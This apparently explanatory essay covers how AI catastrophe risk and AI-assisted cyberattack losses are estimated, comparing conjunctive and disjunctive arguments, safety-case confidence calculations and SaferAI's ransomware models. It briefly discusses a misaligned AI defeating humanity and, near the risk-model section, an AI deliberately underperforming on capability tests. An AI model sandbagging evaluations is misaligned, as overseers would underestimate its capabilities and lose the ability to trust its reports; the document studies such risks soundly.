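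Kaufman pointed out that businesses use the same method to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better than guessing the final figure directly. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. In a discussion of Kaufman's reply, the participant recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Neither example involves one-off events like the loss of control to AI, where nobody can check the steps against past results.

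Carlsmith adds that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Experiments suggest that this is a real danger. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel published a study in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in their well-known 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty. The marble went back in the bag after each draw:

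| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

Most people preferred seven in a row to the even bet, and the even bet to at least one in seven, choosing the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little from it. They expected the same habit to make people too confident in plans with many steps, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part fails. The marble bets in each pair differ in probability by only two percentage points, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

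Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probability of each draw but combined them badly. Silver multiplied correctly but used the wrong numbers. Writing out the steps and multiplying therefore protects a forecaster against the error in the marble experiment, but not against the one Yudkowsky describes.

The multiple-stage fallacy also has a reverse form, in which someone lists many routes to disaster and gives each a probability that looks small. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of disaster. If the forecaster chose 5% only because smaller numbers felt overconfident, and the right figure was 0.5%, the chance is 9.5%. People who argue this way often state no numbers. They say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the reader to supply the inflated probabilities.

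### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the good outcome is the one that requires many things to go right, and that failure at any of them is enough for ruin.

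His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups. The state of the world has to allow a solution, which means, for example, that a leading developer has enough time and governments don't get in the way. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal flaw early enough to fix it. The organisation that builds the AI must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

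Soares anticipates being accused of the same error in reverse. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. Listing more problems, he writes, cannot lower that chance below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

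Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each condition with probability 99%, and a 90% chance that it is not and meets each with probability 78%. Each condition then has about an 80% chance overall:

| Number of conditions | Survival if the conditions were independent | Survival with shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.5% | 10.8% |
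| 30 | 0.1% | 7.4% |

Soares's pessimism therefore depends mainly on his judgement that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AI than it is about other things. His main evidence is the US government's poor response to COVID-19. His pessimism depends much less on the length of the list.

A commenter on Soares's post noticed that Soares assumes a misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity, but doesn't state this as a premise. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed thousands of years of human study of the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Whether or not this argument is convincing, the step needs a probability. Carlsmith's fifth premise is similar, and he gave it a probability of 40%.

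### The same question in both forms

A catastrophe that needs six things to happen is also a catastrophe that any one of six things can prevent. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument this way, with the probability that each premise fails if all the earlier ones have held. Adding up the chances that the chain breaks first at each step gives:

P(no catastrophe) = 35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%

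The second term, for example, is the 65% chance that the first premise holds times the 20% chance that the next one fails. The total is 100% minus the original 5.1%. Trying both versions is a useful check, because if a forecaster's two answers do not add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

Soares's view can also be written in Carlsmith's form. A total above 90% requires six conditional probabilities that average more than about 98%. Yudkowsky complains that the format makes numbers that high look reckless, but anyone who believes the total must accept them.

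The translation also helps to locate the disagreement. If Carlsmith raised premises 3, 4 and 5 to 98% each, his total would be 46%. Most of the gap between that and 90% comes from his doubt that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 and have strong reasons to do so. Calling catastrophe "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" doesn't settle that disagreement, which is about the pace and direction of technology.

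The discussants quoted in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism. But they advised against simply replacing it with a structure in which survival needs many successes, because that leans towards pessimism. They preferred to balance the two.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Carlsmith's product uses one number for each premise, although he was very unsure of all of them. Bates tried to account for this uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to a 2022 essay contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

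Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assign probabilities to an adapted version of Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was below 3% in just over half of the runs. Bates's single best estimate was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because one low probability can shrink a product by a larger factor than one high probability can raise it. Five steps at 60% each give a product of 7.8%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 1.3%, while changing it to 100% raises the product only to 13%.

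Bates got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each run's probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same runs was 9.65%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* argued that only the ordinary average can serve as a probability to act on. One pointed out that 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than Bates's 1.6% for all the runs.

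Another commenter imagined a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The average chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would get 9% and turn the bet down.

The objection is correct for one person's uncertainty about a single event. With only one trial, the two limits that Strigini and Wright proved for repeated uses are the same, and the spread around the average does not change the probability. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling the forecasts of several experts. The commenter with the $80 bet therefore suggested using it to combine the experts' answers on each premise, and then taking an ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty.

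Even the 9.65% may be too low, because the simulation picks each answer from a different person and so treats the answers as unrelated. If one respondent gives 90% to both of two premises and another gives 10% to both, multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 25%. The simulation would likewise miss any tendency for people who expect alignment to be hard to also expect failures to spread.

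Another objection, from a commenter, is that surveys make the multiple-stage fallacy worse. Some respondents will stay near 50% to avoid sounding overconfident, others will forget to condition on the earlier premises, and a few low answers are enough to pull down many of the products. The commenter expected a survey based on a list like Soares's to err just as badly in the other direction. Bates agreed that the model's structure matters, but replied that Carlsmith's was the only published model with numbers to analyse.

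Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and compared the situation to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year. The risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. Precautions suited to a 10% risk would be wrong in either case, so a sensible owner finds out who did the wiring, then replaces it if the electrician was bad and stops worrying otherwise.

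Until the owner finds out about the wiring, 10% is still the fair price of insurance for the first year. Over five years, the chance of at least one fire is 22% with the doubt about the wiring, compared with 41% for a steady risk of 10% a year. Strigini and Wright's limits imply that the doubt lowers this chance.

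## A safety argument in which doubts add up

Carlsmith's six premises together imply a catastrophe, whereas the premises of a safety case together imply that a system is safe. One false premise can therefore leave a safety case's conclusion without support. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Researchers have been sketching safety cases for advanced AI models since about 2024.

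The top claim might be that a model is safe to use in a hospital. Subclaims support it, often one for each hazard or context, and each is supported by further subclaims or by evidence such as test results. A side-claim is something else that must be true for the subclaims to imply the top claim, usually that the list of hazards is complete.

### Confidence in a claim about failure

"This system fails at most once in a million uses" is a claim about a failure probability. An assessor who is 99% confident in the claim has a 1% doubt that the argument for it is right, and that doubt adds to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula:

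risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the system fails once in a million uses if the argument is right and once in a thousand if it is wrong. With 99% confidence in the argument, the risk is about 11 in a million per use, and the 1% doubt accounts for nine-tenths of it. Tightening the claim to one failure in a billion would lower the risk only to about 10 in a million. Raising confidence in the original claim to 99.9% would lower it to about 2 in a million.

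### Adams's rule

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how doubt passes through an argument. If doubt is 1 minus confidence, the doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises:

doubt(conclusion) ≤ doubt(premise 1) + … + doubt(premise n)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound gives an upper limit on the probability of that.

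If a safety case has ten subclaims and an assessor is 99% confident in each, the doubt in the top claim is at most 10%. If the subclaims are independent, that doubt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the assessor needs 99.5% confidence in each of the ten. With a hundred subclaims, each needs 99.95% confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the rule to a claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument has seven parts, so 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. The claim is itself only a small part of a much larger case. The paper lists independence among the rule's assumptions, but the union bound holds without it, even if several parts of the argument depend on the same staff and budget.

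Under Adams's rule, every added premise adds doubt, so a less thorough argument can appear to deserve more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that deleting a whole branch of an argument, including its evidence, raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. The rule applies to the shortened argument only if the branch was redundant, because otherwise the remaining premises no longer imply the conclusion.

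### Soundness before numbers

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, introduced a method for building and judging safety cases. The assessor first checks, without using numbers, whether the subclaims imply the claim above them and whether the evidence is convincing. Reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might be wrong. An unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. The developer has to refute it, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The assessor assigns probabilities only after the defeaters are resolved.

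Evidence for a claim is weak if it would probably look the same even if the claim were false. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's invented examples, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the testers' standard for a correct answer may be wrong. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against cuts this to 13%.

They originally offered two calculations for the numerical step, Adams's sum and the product of the confidences. In 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use, because both gave very low confidence in the top claim and took no account of why an argument had several subclaims.

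### Different reasons for having several subclaims

Their new method chooses the calculation according to how the subclaims relate. In this example, an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61.2% |
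| All must be true, each building on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate situation | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

In the third row, 89% and 95% are the confidences in the later subclaims if the earlier ones are true. In the fourth row, the three situations account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk.

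Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case of separate situations. A system faces two hazards, and the assessor attributes 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. Confidence that the system handles each situation is 90%, 95% and 80%:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

The assessor is 99% confident in the side-claim that these situations are separate and cover everything. Multiplying by that gives 89.6%.

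This average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise, with those probabilities. That assumption may be reasonable for a single mission. But over years of service the system may meet all three situations, and it is safe throughout only if all three subclaims are true. Confidence in that cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three, and Adams's rule guarantees only 65%. Ten equally weighted contexts at 99% average 99%, but the rule guarantees only 90% confidence that the system is safe in all ten. A developer who reports the average should say that it describes one use or one mission, not the whole deployment.

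When each subclaim supports the whole claim on its own, the claim loses its support only if all the subclaims fail, as with layered safeguards. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If static analysis fails whenever testing does, the doubt is 5%, the same as with testing alone.

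Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse enough. This gives about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying gives the evidence no weight if the side-claim is false, but the testing would still count. If confidence instead falls back to 95% when the side-claim is false, the overall figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

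The new method doesn't always help a weak argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for detecting the new cyberattack, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so Adams's rule guarantees nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed that each step assumes the previous one succeeded, so the chain rule applies and the confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%.

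### What prior confidence adds to testing

Testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as airliners need, so conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with prior confidence that the software has no dangerous faults.

In the earlier formula from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, s is that prior confidence and f the failure probability per use if there is a fault. After n independent uses without a failure, the formula becomes:

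P(no failure in the next t uses) = (s + (1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ⁺ᵗ) ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ)

An assessor may be able to defend a value for s but will rarely have good grounds for choosing f. Strigini and Povyakalo proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that it is enough to use the value of f that makes the result lowest. If f were high, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it were tiny, the fault would hardly matter, so the worst value lies in between. With s at 90% and 1,000 uses without failure, the worst f for predicting the next 1,000 is about 1 in 1,400.

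For a large number of clean uses, the formula gives these minimum chances of no failure in future use:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | A tenth as much use again | As much use again | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

An assessor who instead starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets 91%, 50% and 9%.

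Most of the improvement comes from s, which is still the lower bound on the chance of no failure. The tests mainly protect against the possibility that s is misplaced. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of avionics software that is 90% likely to be free of catastrophic faults but would fail on 1% of flights if it had one. Few people would accept that risk. A fault that severe would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of causing no failures in 1,000 flights, so completing that many without failure practically rules it out.

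Developers can also release a system in stages. At first they need confidence only in a few months of use by a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in a larger fleet over a longer period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". Starting with a small fleet limits the early harm if the prior confidence was mistaken.

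Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from the care that went into a program. They suggest basing s on the record of similar products from the same developer, or on how many faults the checking methods usually catch. Either way, the assessor can never be certain that the earlier products were free of faults.

An assumption that is cautious for one claim may be too optimistic for another. If the assessor assumes that any fault would cause failure on almost every use, the software looks dangerous at first, but a single success then seems to prove it free of faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore stress that assessors must work out the worst case separately for each claim and set of observations. They also warn that small departures from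 independence between uses can change the results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when uses may be correlated and other evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can lower a cautious assessor's confidence.

A change of context weakens the evidence too. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car with a clean record in winter that is about to drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and uses the winter record on that basis. Weather and traffic data can support that confidence, but more winter driving cannot remove the remaining 10% doubt.

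### Numbers that fail simple checks

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these results.

One method started with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the hazard list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. In other methods, overall confidence could stay high when nineteen subclaims were strong and one was almost certainly false. Averages also depended on how the assessor divided the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the assessor splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises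 to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use probabilities where they should use logic. An assessor who checked soundness first would reject a case with an almost certainly false subclaim or a badly inadequate hazard list before calculating an average. They call the splitting example contrived, since confidence in each part of a divided test campaign should be lower than in the whole. Weighting by risk also fixes the problem, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the half of the risk that the original subclaim carried.

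The reply works for the extreme examples, but it depends heavily on how assessors judge soundness. One assessor might accept a subclaim with 70% confidence, while another might reject it. If it is accepted alongside nineteen others at 99%, the average is 97.6%, although confidence that all twenty are true can be no higher than 70%. Reporting the weakest subclaim and the sum of doubts next to the average would reveal this problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the older calculations as supplementary warnings.

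In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose marking each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a probability. They accept "true" or "false" only where the evidence is strong or the developer can control whether the claim holds. In their example, a program finds cracks in photographs about as well as experts do, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. That one open question makes the top claim uncertain. The method avoids false precision, but it cannot show when small doubts about a hundred subclaims, each marked true, may add up to a large doubt about the whole system.

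### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In most of the sketches, researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Engineers in other industries also have to justify their decisions throughout design and development. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of those decisions, and that testing it against bird strikes is only one part of the case.

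Conservative Bayesian inference gives a mathematical reason to agree with them. An argument based only on tests of the finished model has to rely on n, the number of clean uses. Evidence about how developers chose the training data and methods could support s, which has the largest effect on the formula's result. But the assessor would need reason to believe that such choices usually produce models without catastrophic faults, and frontier developers have no long record of similar models to cite. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, which nobody has of a large language model.

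Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards weak. Some sketches count only harms above a threshold, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is then unclear whether a known problem, such as a model that pursues a badly specified goal, counts as a hazard before it has caused harm on that scale. In a safety case, this is doubt about the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. If confidence is 99% in each of ten subclaims and 80% in the completeness of the list, the total doubt could be as high as 30%. Most of that doubt would remain however well the developer tested for the listed hazards.

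Habli and colleagues add that these cases usually consider a model's abilities apart from any particular setting. A model that supplies dangerous biological knowledge does harm only if someone has the intent and resources to use it, and a model that advises doctors can do harm that no test for weapons knowledge would reveal. They propose joining the argument about the general-purpose model to separate arguments about the system built around it and the ethics of its use. This fuller case has more premises, so by Adams's rule each must be less doubtful to give the same overall confidence.

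Most of the sketches estimate risk in words. Feakins and colleagues accept this as legitimate and doubt that many of the quantitative methods from other industries will work for frontier AI. They also object to steps that go from evidence to a claim without an argument. One example is the step to the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", in the template that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used for its calculations. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor would have to repair such a step before assigning a probability to anything above it.

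Developers usually rely on monitoring after release to deal with attacks that nobody has foreseen, but monitoring may not catch a new kind of attack in time. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to show that each remaining doubt carries negligible risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that this is difficult for the doubt about monitoring, because nobody knows how much damage a new kind of attack would do.

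Even a well-argued safety case may not make a system safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, and say that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise.

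## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattack risk

Most of the safety cases sketched for frontier AI describe risk in words. In December 2025 a group led by SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to express it in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for estimating how much harm people could do with the help of an AI model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their nine models multiplies four factors:

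yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. The researchers favoured attacks that were already common, realistic for the attacker and likely to become easier with AI. They then compared the expected loss without AI to the expected loss if attackers had full use of the best AI of October 2025:

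| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small or medium firm | Invoice fraud | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data-rich organisation | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium firm | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Crime group of about ten | Banks and online businesses | Overloading a service | Higher |
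| Crime group of about ten | Small or medium firm | Ransomware | Higher |
| Crime group of about ten | Large firm | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level unit | Regional power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level unit | Major power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state unit | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The researchers first estimated each factor for attacks without AI, using crime reports, surveys and figures from security companies. An outside expert reviewed each model. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

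AI's effect is harder to estimate because there is little record of it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, as US nuclear regulators sometimes do. Murray's team asked experts to interpret two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws.

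For each step of an attack, the experts considered about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated how likely the step would be to succeed if attackers had full access to an AI and that task were the hardest it could reliably solve. These estimates convert an AI's benchmark result into a probability that the step succeeds. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They then discussed and revised their answers.

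The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single model, so the experts covered only the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight models by playing five invented security experts. It also made estimates for the ransomware model, which allowed a comparison with the human experts.

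### One model from inputs to total

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model the attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it. The attack has nine steps that can fail, and all nine must succeed. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the estimates with AI come from the simulated experts:

| Input | Best guess without AI | Most common value with AI |
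|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) |
| Running code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) |
| Mapping the network | 85% (70–95%) | Not re-estimated |
| Spreading through it | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) |
| Collecting data | 90% (75–95%) | Not re-estimated |
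| Keeping remote control | 90% (80–100%) | Not re-estimated |
| Sending data out | 85% (70–90%) | Not re-estimated |
| Locking files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) |
| Ransom if paid | $0.55m | $0.63m ($0.19m–$1.14m) |

Without AI, the nine probabilities multiply to 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed about 128 times a year. Each success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom. The total is about $102 million a year.

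Several inputs come from rough calculations. For example, the researchers started from 700 criminal teams and assumed that 200 were groups of about ten skilled people. They then multiplied 200 by the share that attacks firms of this size (40%), the share that both locks and steals data (40%), and the share that gets in through a software flaw (29%). That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Multiplying the shares assumes that these choices are unrelated.

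The model uses 200 attempts a year, a figure based on three estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two higher estimates rest on an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using the model's own rate of 6.4% instead raises them to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the published range.

### Simulating uncertain inputs

Without AI, multiplying the low ends of all the ranges gives a loss of about $29,000 a year, and multiplying the high ends gives about $16 billion. Neither is a realistic limit, because the inputs are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Murray's team instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which multiplied random draws from the ranges and repeated this 100,000 times. Bates used the same method with answers about Carlsmith's premises.

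A simulation can also give a very different average from the product of the best guesses. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt must pass two steps. The best guess for each step is a 10% chance of success, but there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 60%. Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 successes a year. The simulated results are:

| | 10 successes | 60 successes | 360 successes | Average |
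|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two uncertainties are independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 40 |
| One unknown raises both steps together | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80 |

The average is 40 in the first row because each step's average probability is 20%, not 10%. In the second row, both steps depend on the same unknown, such as whether AI is much better at attacks than expected. The uncertainty about each step is the same as in the first row, but the average doubles and the worst outcome becomes five times as likely.

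The ransomware model has lopsided ranges like these. Without AI, the best guess for the number of criminal groups is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The type of curve the researchers fit to such a range has an average of roughly 18. Using 18 instead of 10 would by itself raise the loss from $102 million to more than $180 million.

With AI, multiplying the most common values for the nine steps gives about 10%, but the simulation's most common result is 1.6%, with a range from 0.4% to 15%. The simulation's result is lower because one unusually low value among the nine is enough to lower the product. The most common total is $103 million a year, with a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

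The $103 million figure with AI is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million figure without AI is a product of best guesses, so their similarity does not show that AI makes no difference. Multiplying the most common input values for the case with AI gives roughly $250 million, about two and a half times the figure without AI.

Lopsided ranges also help explain why AI appears to reduce the risk in two of the nine models. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. In the invented example, an estimator who kept the best guess of 10% for each step but left out the possibility of 60% would reduce the average from 40 successes to 10, even if AI had made nothing harder for the attackers.

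### What the Bayesian network connects

The researchers arrange the inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. Arrows run from the benchmark results to the steps of the attack, so a more capable AI can raise the probabilities of several steps at once, as in the second row of the example. But for the published results, the researchers fixed each benchmark at one level, so those results don't include any uncertainty about how capable the AI is.

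Each run of the simulation uses one expert's estimates for every step. This preserves any tendency for experts who expect AI to help with one step to expect it to help with the others. Bates's simulation did not preserve this link.

Each step's probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. This agrees with the chain rule if no step can succeed until all the earlier ones have. Some steps in the nine models can succeed in more than one way. The researchers assume the methods are independent if the attacker can try them all, and count only the chosen method if the attacker has to choose.

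Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models leave out two connections. The models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success separately, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. The models also leave out the possibility that tests underestimate what an AI can do, perhaps because the AI deliberately performs badly, which would make every estimate based on those tests too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such underestimation to matter more than any other input once someone adds it.

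### Combining the scenarios into one figure

Expected losses from different scenarios can be added, whether or not the attacks are related, as long as no loss appears in more than one scenario, but adding percentiles can give the wrong percentile for the total. Suppose each of two scenarios has a 4% chance of a $1 billion loss this year and otherwise causes no loss. The expected total is $80 million. The 95th percentile of each scenario's loss is zero, and so is the sum of the two percentiles. But if the scenarios are independent, there is a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so the 95th percentile of the total is $1 billion. If one advance in AI would cause both losses, the chance of any loss falls to 4%, but the loss would be $2 billion.

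An analyst has to simulate the scenarios together to estimate the chance that total losses exceed some amount. The published ranges are not enough for this because they describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The difference matters most for rare and very costly attacks, such as sabotage of a power grid.

Scenarios can also overlap. The model of criminals who steal and sell passwords includes the damage from later ransomware attacks that use those passwords. The two ransomware models cover only attacks that begin with a software flaw, so they don't overlap with it. If an analyst widened them to include stolen passwords, the sum would count some attacks twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models, so that the output of one becomes an input to the next. The sum can also be too low. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI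 Risk Management* (2025) points out that attacks can spread through connected systems, so a model of one target may miss damage elsewhere.

Murray's team published no overall figure for the nine models, because scenarios specific enough to estimate left most cybercrime uncovered. To estimate the total from a few scenarios, an analyst has to know what share of it they represent. For attacks without AI, the ransomware model implies about $21 million a year in ransom payments. Recorded payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024, so the scenario represents about 2.6% of the total, and scaling it up means multiplying by about 39.

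The same ratio can convert a limit for society into a limit for one scenario. If a regulator would tolerate $1 billion a year in extra ransom payments, this scenario's share would be about $26 million. But this assumes that AI increases all ransom payments by the same proportion. The nine models give little support for that assumption, since in them AI raises the estimated loss from ransomware attacks on smaller firms and lowers it for attacks on large ones.

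### A broad list of hazards in place of nine scenarios

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), describes a broader framework that covers harms to society in general. Assessors go through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. They then trace the ways each item could lead to harm.

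The framework aggregates in stages. The assessor first places each harm in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, which can each span a factor of ten. For misuse, the likelihood comes from a short version of the chain rule:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

A ten-level matrix then combines likelihood and severity into a risk level. A workbook collects these levels into a report card, which aggregates the estimates across the list's four categories. The totals therefore come from bands, whereas Murray's team simulates losses in dollars.

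Combining probability bands can produce a very wide range. If 20 hazards each have a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 2%. Reporting only the highest band would leave out the upper end of that range. Adding the categories' probabilities could count the same path to harm more than once, because a single path may run from a capability, through a tool, to an area of society, and so belong to several categories.

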